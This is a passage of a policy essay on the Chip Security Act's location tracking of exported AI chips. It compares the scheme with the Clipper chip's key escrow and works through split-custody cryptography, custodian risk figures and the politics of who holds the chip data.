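The gap over remote users has already led to other rules. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Dylan Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued restrictions on remote access and began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Enforcing limits on remote access requires knowing who a cloud company's customers are, and a record of those customers would be much more sensitive than a signal delay.

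### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has changed a good deal since May 2025. By July of that year, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, gave several ways to comply:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
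- signal timing through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the choice of methods in the version it passed in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes that text and compares its deadlines with those of the original bill:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
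| Rules for reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | "shall" | "may", within two years of the assessment |

If the President signs the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and any stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. Rehman, who wants faster action, assumes that industry pressure caused the delay. The longer deadlines give engineers time to test the system, which Clipper's critics had wanted from the government.

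Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, so some visits should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sensible, and the loose wording matters more because Commerce could accept audits instead of timing. The bill may also let some companies vouch for their own chips, but only if they already control those chips securely.

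Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026, Huizenga offered the House a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would have Commerce start its assessment on the day the law took effect. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that leading senators had put the Senate's version into a package of amendments to the defence bill, with two other bills on exports to China. The White House had not yet taken a public position on any of the three.

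Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. *Politico* called it a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, as of 4 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three bills but had not released the final text. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which may not keep the March wording.

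### Who would hold the data

The CAIS Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that companies would receive the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Agencies would have no live feed. Elsewhere, the same page sets a higher threshold, saying that companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

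The March 2026 text gives the government more information than either description suggests. It requires a report to BIS, the export enforcement agency, if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A company would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding and did not recover, even without evidence that anyone had moved it. This makes sense for enforcement, since a smuggler might start by unplugging the chip. But BIS would also regularly receive records about innocent owners whose chips had ordinary faults.

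Rehman also points to a clause that would let Commerce keep its own record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman favors making this record compulsory, partly because it could help verify compliance with a future AI treaty. If Commerce used the power, the government would have a central registry even if companies ran all the location checks. The bill does not require split custody of the records. Attorney General Reno published rules for releasing Clipper's keys, but Rehman's account mentions no equivalent rules for releasing these records.

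Who holds the data in practice may depend on existing software. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 as a free, optional service, and BIS audits use the records it produces, according to Stanciuc. In its announcement on 30 November 2026, Nvidia did not make clear whether BIS would receive data outside those audits. It also gave no deadline for the newer cloud companies outside the United States to start using the tool, and did not explain what would happen to those that refused.

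### What the industry said about feasibility

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups urged the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a thorough technical review first. They wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale", and pointed out that many data centres have no connection to outside networks. The CAIS Action Fund replied that unconnected sites could use audits or certification. It called the demand for proof at scale a catch-22, arguing that the associations opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology.

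In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association still called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia, one of its members, said privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

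Foster sponsored the bill and had an interest in giving this account, but other evidence supports it and makes it hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible. Researchers had demonstrated signal timing on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling location software "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's customers are already using Fleet Intelligence.

The objection that Fleet Intelligence is untested is stronger if it means untested against smugglers. The software runs on 100,000 chips, but the customers who chose to install it had little reason to cheat, so their use doesn't show that it would catch someone who tried to deceive it. The tool also needs signed reports, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. Those chips are newer than the H100s that smugglers have been selling openly in Shenzhen.

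### The Chinese summons and Nvidia's statement

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 contained one. Transformer links the Chinese questions to the Chip Security Act and notes that neither the bill nor signal timing requires a backdoor.

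Nvidia replied the following week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed to Washington as much as Beijing. The company said its chips had no such features and should never have them. It argued that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It cited the Clipper chip as its historical example.

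Nvidia described Clipper's origin and purpose correctly, but its account of the failure was less accurate. It said researchers had found fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". The flaw Matt Blaze found was in a hardware system, and it let users evade government access but did not help anyone read or alter another person's calls. Nvidia's claim that escrow had created a central weakness was better supported, although no one is known to have stolen Clipper's keys.

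The company also said that a government backdoor had undermined users' confidence. The hostile comments on the draft standard support this, although customers had other reasons not to buy.

Clipper is a poor example of the danger of kill switches, which was Nvidia's main warning, because the government could have listened to a Clipper telephone but could not have switched it off. The case against kill switches needs other arguments, such as the risk that a hacker could disable the many hospitals and vehicles that use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was responding to a real proposal, since both Foster's early plan and *Secure, Governable Chips* had included ways to stop a chip from working. But it did not explain how the lesson of Clipper would apply to a system that only measures location.

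Nvidia did accept one kind of monitoring, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The CAIS Action Fund used this sentence against the company but left out the word "optional". The omission matters because the dispute is about a legal requirement, and a customer who has to run a tracking program has only limited control over it.

Nvidia has since weakened its own distinction. Non-US neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which Voltgrid News calls a condition of buying. They will still know about the software, but their consent will mean less if the alternative is to go without Nvidia's chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to use the tool if that helped customers get approval. In the 1990s the US government offered software companies a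 similar bargain, with easier exports in return for key recovery.

### Hardware or software

The CAIS Action Fund first replies to the Clipper comparison by saying that location checks need only a software update, whereas Clipper needed a special chip in every telephone. This is largely right, and it removes some of Clipper's practical problems. Engineers can fix a software flaw on chips already in use, but nobody could lengthen a Clipper chip's checksum or change its device unique key.

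The difference from Clipper is smaller than it sounds. A location check depends on a secret key the manufacturer has already built into the chip, and owners cannot replace it, just as Clipper's owners could not replace theirs. The March 2026 text also allows mechanisms in hardware, and Commerce could require stronger ones later. Key escrow still failed in the 1990s after it moved to software.

A remote update could make a program that now reports only signal delays also report how busy the chip is. Independent experts could watch for such changes if the code were public. They may be able to do so for Fleet Intelligence, which Martin reports Nvidia offers as an open-source project.

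### Content or location

The CAIS Action Fund's strongest point in reply is that timing software has no access to what a chip is computing. Clipper, by contrast, was designed to let investigators listen to private conversations. Never collecting sensitive data protects it better than any way of dividing custody, because there is no key to the data that anyone could steal.

Clipper had one feature that resembles a location check, the serial number each chip sent with a call. Both identify a piece of equipment without revealing its contents, so the objections to collecting serial numbers are more relevant to location checks than the objections to wiretapping are.

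The reply describes the least intrusive system that would satisfy the law, and real systems may collect more. Fleet Intelligence, for example, monitors the health of chips as well as collecting the telemetry it uses to assess location, according to Martin. The CAIS Action Fund itself argues that the power data that companies already collect could reveal training schedules. It makes this point to show, fairly, that location data is harmless by comparison, but the point is also a reason to keep the two kinds of data apart. A custodian who held both would know where and when a company was training its next model.

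The hardware-enabled mechanisms that O'Gara and colleagues studied in 2025 are a harder case, because the chips would produce evidence of how a developer uses them. Someone who accepts the CAIS Action Fund's answer on location checks could still reasonably object to the workload records that verifying an AI treaty might require.

### Secret or public

The US government kept Clipper's algorithms secret, but it announced the programme, took comments on the standard and published the rules for releasing keys. The CAIS Action Fund is therefore only partly right to call Clipper "a classified government program with secret algorithms". Nvidia blurred the same point when it wrote that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Everyone who followed the debate knew that Clipper gave the government access, but this openness did not make people accept it.

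Secrecy hurt Clipper because most outside experts could not test its technical details. The Chip Security Act should allow more outside scrutiny. Commerce would have to consult the public and report to Congress, and the method of timing a signal is simple enough for anyone to check. But to judge how easily a smuggler might fool a working system, outsiders would still need permission to attack it, including the part of the chip that protects its key.

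### Government or company custody

Two government agencies would have held Clipper's keys, while the CAIS Action Fund expects companies to control "the entire verification process". Company control would keep most of the data from officials unless something went wrong. It would also resemble the key recovery schemes of the later 1990s, which moved the keys to private custodians and still met strong opposition from security experts.

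Company custody has a particular weakness in export enforcement. The CAIS Action Fund argues that chip makers profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up, and quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If so, the bill would rely on companies to hold evidence of smuggling that they may prefer not to find. Clipper's custodians had the opposite problem, because they were part of the government that wanted the keys.

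CSET's proposal to have a certified third party run the servers would address the conflict of interest better than either arrangement. However, BIS would certify the operator, so the operator's independence from the government would depend on how easily BIS could withdraw the certificate. A third party would also be one more organisation for a foreign intelligence service to attack, and if Commerce also kept its own registry, there would be two copies of much of the information.

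## Technical failures that would carry over to split custody of chip data

The Chip Security Act does not require split custody, so this section tests a simple hypothetical design against Clipper's failures. Chip owners encrypt their records before depositing them with a body that holds no key. Three custodians in separate organisations each hold a share of the key. Any two of them can together open a record that an inspector has named, but none can open one alone. The cryptography for this already exists, but the risk figures below are illustrative.

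### One record from deposit to deletion

The custodians first need a shared key that none of them knows. *Thetacrypt* (2025), which describes a service for running threshold cryptography on several computers, notes that such schemes require a setup phase to distribute the key material. Clipper's equivalent was weak because one workstation held the complete keys to a whole batch of chips. Three custodians can avoid this if each draws its own straight line on graph paper and tells each colleague the line's height at that colleague's position:

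| | Starting height (secret) | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First custodian's line | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second custodian's line | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Third custodian's line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Each custodian adds up its column and keeps the total as its share. The shares 10, 13 and 16 lie on a line that starts at 7, which is the key. Any two custodians could work out the key by combining their shares, but nobody has had to do so.

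On 3 December 2026, the operator's software for the invented chip 7F3A-0291 in Johor Bahru takes nine readings every second, which fill a file of about 3.5 megabytes by midnight. The software encrypts the file under a new record key, attaches a number that lets the custodians recover that key, and labels the file with the chip's identity and the date. The chip signs the package. The storage body checks the signature, keeps the package and publishes a short mathematical fingerprint of it, so anyone can later tell whether the package has changed.

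If 100,000 chips do this every day, the storage body receives 36.5 million files a year, or about 126 terabytes. Splitting the files themselves among three custodians would triple that, while splitting a short key would add almost nothing. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* explains that in this kind of sharing, each share is as large as the secret.

In February an inspector suspects that the operator trained a large model without declaring it, and asks the custodians to open the chip's file for 3 December. Each custodian contacts the office that authorised the inspection and confirms that the authorisation covers this chip and date, a check that Clipper's custodians did not have to make.

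The custodians can then help open the file without combining their shares. In this example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so the shares 10, 13 and 16 can be replaced by their remainders after dividing by 11, which are 10, 2 and 5.

1. The custodians have published the public key, 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, remainder 13.
2. When the operator's software made the deposit, it picked a random number, 4. It attached 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 to the file and used 13<sup>4</sup> = 28,561, remainder 18, as the record key.
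3. The first custodian raises the attached 16 to the power of its share, 10, and sends the inspector the remainder, 13.
4. The second custodian raises 16 to the power of 2 and sends the remainder, 3.
5. The inspector squares the first answer (169, remainder 8) and divides by the second. Dividing by 3 here means multiplying by 8, because 3 × 8 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 8 × 8 = 64, remainder 18, which is the record key.

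This works because the line's starting height is twice the first share minus the second, or 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Squaring the first answer doubles its exponent, and dividing by the second answer subtracts the second exponent.

The inspector can now read one file. These answers will not open other files, which have different random numbers, whereas the key that opened one Clipper call opened every call on that chip. But only the custodians' refusal to answer for files outside the request keeps the inspector from reading them, and two dishonest custodians could open all 36.5 million. Requiring a public entry for each release, a simple version of Green and colleagues' proposal for access that leaves evidence, would not stop custodians who were willing to skip the entry.

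Suppose the storage body may keep a file for a year. After it deletes the file, a thief or a forgotten backup may still have a copy. The custodians therefore use a new key each month and destroy their shares of it when that month's files expire. At least two of the three custodians must do this, because any two shares can open the files but one cannot. The inspector's readable copy must be deleted separately, as a decrypted Clipper call would have had to be.

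### What splitting the key is worth

Assume that each custodian has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others, and a separate 2% chance of losing its share. The yearly risks are then:

| Arrangement | A thief gets the key | The key becomes unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the whole key | 2% | 2% |
| Two halves, both needed | 0.04% | 4% |
| Three shares, any two enough | 0.12% | 0.12% |

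Suppose each custodian independently has a 2% chance of being breached and a 2% chance of losing its share. If the key is split into two halves, a thief must breach both custodians, and the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If any two of three shares can recover the key, the chance of breaching exactly two custodians is 3 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98, because there are three possible pairs. Including the small chance of breaching all three, the total is about 0.12%. With two halves, losing either one makes the key unrecoverable, which has a chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. With three shares, the custodians would have to lose at least two.

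Two halves are therefore fifty times safer from theft than a single custodian, but twice as likely to end in permanent loss. Three shares are about seventeen times safer than a single custodian from both theft and loss. They also help when a custodian gives a wrong answer, because the inspector can ask another.

Even experts can lose keys. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research annulled its own election because one of three trustees had lost a decryption key and the system needed all three. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, names the trustee as Moti Yung, who had co-designed one of the software escrow schemes of the 1990s. The association decided to rerun the election with a system that needs only two of the three keys, which means that two trustees can now collude to read individual votes.

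Splitting a key also gives thieves more places to attack, as Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018) warn in the draft of NIST's report *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*. With three custodians, the chance that a thief steals at least one share in a year is 5.9%. A single share reveals nothing, but a thief can keep it until they steal another. Over ten years, the chance of collecting two shares of the same key is 8.8%.

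The custodians can prevent most of this by refreshing their shares. They switch to a line that still starts at 7 but climbs by 5, and hold 12, 17 and 22 instead of 10, 13 and 16. A thief who stole 10 from the first custodian last year and steals 17 from the second this year will draw a line that starts at 3, the wrong key. With a yearly refresh, the ten-year risk falls from 8.8% to 1.2%. They must erase the old shares, and they should refresh on a schedule because they may never notice a theft.

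### When one fault reaches every custodian

These figures depend on the custodians failing independently. They may not, if they run the same software or rent computers from the same company. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an event that exposes every custodian at once:

| Arrangement | Independent breaches only | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 2% | 2.98% |
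| Two halves, both needed | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| Three shares, any two enough | 0.12% | 1.12% |
| Five shares, any three enough | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Splitting custody between two custodians is now only about three times safer than using one, instead of fifty times. Adding more custodians barely helps, because the risk stays at 1% or above however many there are. The government would do more good by spending money on making the custodians different from each other.

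Clipper's two custodians belonged to departments that were later breached in the same hacking campaign. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network management software many federal agencies used, and through it breached several of them. Fortune (2020) lists the Treasury and Commerce, which includes NIST, among the victims. Fortune also cites an earlier GAO survey in which 14 of 23 agencies had adopted none of the recommended basic safeguards for their technology suppliers.

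The SolarWinds hackers would probably not have obtained Clipper's keys from disks in a safe, but the connected workstations of the planned Target System would have been more exposed. A custodian can also leak information even if its share stays secret. Gizmodo's *The SolarWinds Hack Was More Humiliating for the Government Than We Thought* describes hackers doing as they pleased in Treasury e-mail accounts. A hacker who could read a custodian's e-mail would learn which chips inspectors were asking about.

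Custodians could run different operating systems on equipment from different suppliers, a kind of diversity that NIST discusses. Someone would then have to write, test and repair three versions of the software. All three would still follow the same protocol, so a flaw in it would affect them all.

### Seven failures and three kinds of record

Clipper and its successors had seven technical weaknesses that might recur with chip data. How far each one would do so depends on the kind of record:

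| Failure | Location records | Chip registry | Workload records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated target | Partly: one entry reveals little, the whole file more | Yes: officials need to read it every day | Partly: a thief can read opened files but not sealed ones |
| Unverifiable deposits | Mostly avoidable: the server measures the delay itself | Yes, unless someone checks against sales or inspects | Yes: the operator controls the source |
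| Long retention | Mostly avoidable: each check replaces the last | Yes: investigators need past owners | Partly: custodians can destroy old keys |
| Rapid access | Yes: software needs each result immediately | Yes: software looks up entries all day | Mostly avoidable: inspectors can often wait days |
| Complexity | Low | Moderate: every sale needs an update | High: millions of files and many live keys |
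| Fixed hardware | Yes: the owner cannot replace the signing key | Slight: only the chip's identity is fixed | Partly: some sensors are part of the chip |
| Secret design | Avoidable, except perhaps for server locations | Avoidable | Partly: publishing detection rules helps evaders |

The records that suit split custody best, those of workloads, are also the hardest to trust.

### A concentrated target

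Hackers recently breached government records much like a chip registry. The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026) reports an intrusion into Global Affairs Canada's online export control system, which handles permits for military goods and technology (Washenko, 2026, *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*). A week earlier, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau had taken systems offline after a hack. It gave affected financial institutions more time to file reports but did not disclose what the attackers might have accessed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*).

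Split keys could have protected closed files in such systems, but not those that officials were still working on. A registry of readable entries loses the separation that Clipper had between its keys and the calls they opened. Suppose the storage body, like each custodian, has a 2% yearly risk of a breach. If its files are readable, the thief's chance of success is 2%. If the files are sealed, the thief also needs two shares, and the chance of getting everything in the same year falls to 0.0024%, or about one in 42,000. (A common cause that reached the storage body as well as the custodians would bring it back to about 1%.)

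A registry could recover some of that separation. A location check needs only a chip's identity and declared country, so the regulator could leave those readable and keep the owner's name, street address and past sales encrypted unless a check failed. Clipper's custodians also held serial numbers without the owners' names. Sellers could still add entries, because anyone can encrypt data with a public key. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed a check each year, the custodians would handle about four requests to decrypt records per working day.

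The disadvantage is that officials could not browse the sealed entries, so they might miss a pattern that could expose a smuggler, such as a small company buying chips through six different resellers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes declarations of ownership as less sensitive than declarations of use, so a regulator might reasonably accept more risk with a registry than with workload records.

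### Deposits that nobody can check

In chip monitoring, the party under suspicion supplies much of the data, which is a more basic problem than the false access fields that Blaze demonstrated. Hardware security usually protects a chip's user from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the user may be the attacker.

This problem affects location records least, because a landmark server measures the delay with its own clock. An adversary could still tamper with that clock or flood the server with traffic, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected servers and repeating the measurements. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract the keys stored on it, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

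Inspectors of a chip registry have to check both that the entries are accurate and that none are missing. If an owner registers only 900 of 1,000 chips, all 900 entries can be accurate, and the custodians won't discover the other 100 chips from them, however careful they are. Comparing the buyers' deposits with the chip designers' sales records would catch some omissions, but a reseller could still hide what happened after the first sale.

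Workload records are the hardest to verify because utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and measurements of memory traffic come from hardware that the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) says that relying on them would require tamper-resistant ways to read them and monitoring software that can prove its identity, neither of which exists yet. Ansari considers the performance counters in current chips the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the data centre cooperated.

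Micali's checkable deposits would not solve this, because a genuine key can open a file full of false readings. Random inspections would do more. If an operator falsified 1% of its files and inspectors opened 200 at random, they would have an 87% chance of opening at least one false file. To recognise it as false, they would need evidence from another source. For example, 1,000 chips might report using 200 kilowatts in total while the electricity company's meter shows 750. Cooling and other equipment would probably explain only part of the difference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives a formula for the maximum amount of hidden computation that a given power reading would allow.

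Network traffic could provide a second check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap a cluster's connections and capture the traffic in a way that both sides could trust. Inspectors could compare the captured traffic with what the operator had declared. The design is only schematic, and it is not meant to find undeclared clusters.

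### How long to keep records and how fast to open them

A regulator could avoid much of the 2015 objection about forward secrecy by keeping less data. It could keep the record of a successful location check only until the next check, and keep records of failed checks for investigators. Workload records are most sensitive while a developer is still preparing a model, so their value to a rival should fall once the model is on sale. Keeping them for 90 days instead of a year would cut the number of files at risk from 36.5 million to 9 million, but inspectors who became suspicious later would no longer have the evidence.

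A registry must keep its records longer, because investigators who find a smuggled chip will want to know every previous owner. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a useful life of about three years, which sets a rough minimum for keeping records. Custodians who keep sealed histories that long would need to refresh their shares several times. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery in financial technology, lists exposed shares and stale fragments among the ways a thief might reconstruct a key.

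The clearest advantage of workload records over wiretaps is that inspectors can usually wait a few days for access. This gives the custodians time to confirm a request by telephone and lets them keep their shares offline. The 2015 argument against combining split keys with rapid access is therefore much weaker here.

The new American rule on remote access, for example, could be enforced at this pace. Exporters will need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in certain other countries, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An inspector could use billing records at the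 end of the month to check whether a customer has used that many. Ansari notes that cloud companies already log chip type and hours used, and such totals would reveal much less than per-second readings.

Location checks and registry lookups need immediate answers, so the custodians could not confirm each request by hand. False alarms could also leave them no time to check workload requests. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every ten years, and every alarm led to a request, the custodians would receive about 27 requests a day and would be tempted to stop confirming them by telephone.

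### More machinery, but fewer parties

Chip monitoring involves far fewer parties than the key recovery plans of the 1990s or the access mandate that critics analysed in 2015. It involves a handful of leading chip designers, a limited number of large data centres and perhaps one export agency per country, so custodians could learn to recognise every official entitled to make a request. The software is also less experimental than it was, since *Thetacrypt* implements several threshold schemes and NIST is standardising them.

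Split custody makes an ordinary encrypted database much more complex. If keys changed monthly and data were kept for a year, each custodian would have to guard about a dozen key shares at any time, plus backups, and refresh and destroy them on schedule. *SoK* describes how thieves can bypass institutional custody without breaking any cryptography, by compromising staff devices, backups or the software that enforces the approval rules.

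Brandão and colleagues also caution that a higher threshold does not always improve security. If the model required all three shares, independent thefts would expose the key in only 0.0008% of years, but the custodians would lose it in 5.9%. They might then make extra backups, each of which a thief could steal. A regulator that did not need workload records would avoid most of this complexity.

### Fixed hardware and secret designs

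Owners of Clipper devices could not change their chips' keys, but in this model the custodians' public key would be part of ordinary software, so the operators could replace it within days if someone stole two shares. Files encrypted with the old key would remain at risk only if the thief had already copied them or could still copy them.

The chip's own signing key and its built-in sensors are much harder to replace. In *Part II* of a study of hardware for verifying AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add new security features to all the leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Updating the chips' built-in software would be faster but would depend on the hardware security they already had.

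Replacing chips frequently would limit the harm from flaws somewhat. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if each generation fixes the flaws of the previous one, attackers have to start again every few years. A Clipper telephone could have stayed in use for much longer. But a smuggler who can exploit a flaw today would not need it to last, and a flaw in 100,000 chips could do a lot of damage in three years.

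Secrecy is the easiest of Clipper's failures to avoid. A program for depositing chip records, unlike Skipjack, would be useless without the escrow, so a regulator could publish all of it and invite experts to attack it. Petrie and Aarne also want the hardware to be open to audit, and would allow updates to the monitoring software only if enough designated parties approve. That would extend split custody to the software itself and make it harder for one government or company to expand the monitoring unnoticed.

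Regulators would still have reasons to keep some things secret. A smuggler who knew where the landmark servers were could plan a better deception, and an operator who knew exactly how software recognised training runs could disguise them. A regulator could let outside researchers test the detection rules in confidence, but operators would then face accusations based on rules they were not allowed to see.

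## Political failures that would carry over

Fixing Clipper's technical weaknesses would not have made people want it. Customers disliked the idea of a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt, and Congress never required anyone to buy one. Some of the political conditions behind that failure already hold for chip data, while others have nearly reversed.

### Custodians under one authority

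Clipper's custodians belonged to the Commerce and Treasury departments, and the President could give orders to both. An export rule in November 2026 showed how little independence the two departments have from each other when the White House wants something. BIS, which is part of Commerce, announced restrictions on remote access to AI chips and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them and directed it to act (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

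The fellow's surprise suggests this is rare, and nobody has shown that it was improper. But it is a bad sign for any scheme in which BIS and a Treasury bureau each hold one share of a key. Officials who can write another department's regulations could probably also persuade it to release its share.

Custodians from different branches of government, sectors or countries would stop some threats that two agencies cannot. In this comparison, both custodians must agree before anyone can open a record:

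| Custodians | Stops a thief or corrupt clerk at one of them? | Stops an improper order from the President? | Stops secret US reading of a foreign owner's records? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two executive agencies | Yes | No | No | Both may obey the same order |
| An agency and a court | Yes | Yes, if the judge refuses | Only if the judge objects | Judges may have to rule on their own court's mistakes |
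| An agency and a company | Yes | Partly: the company can sue, but may need the government's goodwill | Partly | The company may protect a customer |
| A US agency and a Malaysian one | Yes | Yes, if Malaysia refuses | Yes, if Malaysia refuses | Malaysia may block a justified inspection |

A court is the best protection against the President, but an American judge applying American law would not reassure many foreign owners. A Malaysian custodian might reassure them more. But Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), so its officials might be slow to release a record that could close a large data centre.

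The number of shares needed to open a record matters as much as the choice of custodians. Suppose BIS, a Treasury bureau and a court each hold a share, and any two shares can open a record. The two agencies can then ignore the court. Replacing the Treasury bureau with a Malaysian agency removes that problem, but BIS and the court could still open a Malaysian company's records without Malaysia. To prevent this, the rules would have to require Malaysia's share every time, and a diplomatic quarrel could then stop every inspection.

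### Remedies for the companies being monitored

Clipper's rules for releasing escrowed keys explicitly gave no rights to the people whose calls the government intercepted. Owners of monitored chips are in a stronger position because most are companies with lawyers, and a court can estimate the losses from leaked trade secrets. But they would still need a legal right to sue, which Congress would have to create.

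Suppose a network fault hides 2,000 chips at an honest data centre in Johor for two weeks. The chip maker reports them to BIS and holds up the owner's next order. The owner needs to know about the report, see the evidence and get a quick independent inspection. Immediate notice would also warn a smuggler, so the law could let a judge delay notice for a limited time. The law should also provide compensation when an official carelessly leaks records, which the unsuccessful Clipper bill of 1994 did not do.

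The remote access rule is a discouraging precedent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it took effect on 19 November, the day a 60-day public comment period began. NIST, by contrast, took comments on Clipper before adopting the standard. The law firm also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data centre deployments were legal. If a company handed over records to prove its honesty, officials could therefore use them to argue that it had already broken the law.

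### How foreign buyers have reacted

In the 1990s, American software companies wanted to sell to foreign customers who distrusted escrow. Abelson and colleagues describe how the government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption out of web browsers from companies such as Microsoft and Netscape. American companies risked losing these customers to foreign suppliers.

China's distrust of chip tracking is just as strong. Its regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025, and Beijing later denounced the plan to add three chip bills to the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the export controls are meant to keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it made $2.4 billion there last quarter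 from less advanced chips. Losing that revenue would hurt Nvidia, but the risk is smaller than the one American software companies faced when they wanted to sell strong encryption worldwide.

Buyers in Southeast Asia matter more to the success of tracking. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with the new American restrictions. Two weeks later he asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) says Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers.

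Singapore was cooperative too. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a statement in which the government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details of the rule with American officials.

These responses are very different from the European resistance to key recovery, but they are weak evidence of trust. Both governments were responding mainly to licensing and remote access rules, not to tracking itself. They also had reason to be polite, because countries that tolerate evasion could, according to Stan, face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

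Private buyers and lenders have been more nervous. Mustaffa reports that they are reassessing Malaysian projects, especially those that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. Their anxiety comes mostly from the prospect of losing customers and would exist even if no chip reported its location. In 2025 Transformer described a longer-term worry that buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Huawei's chips were then far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers who wanted the best chips had little choice, but they may leave if a rival catches up.

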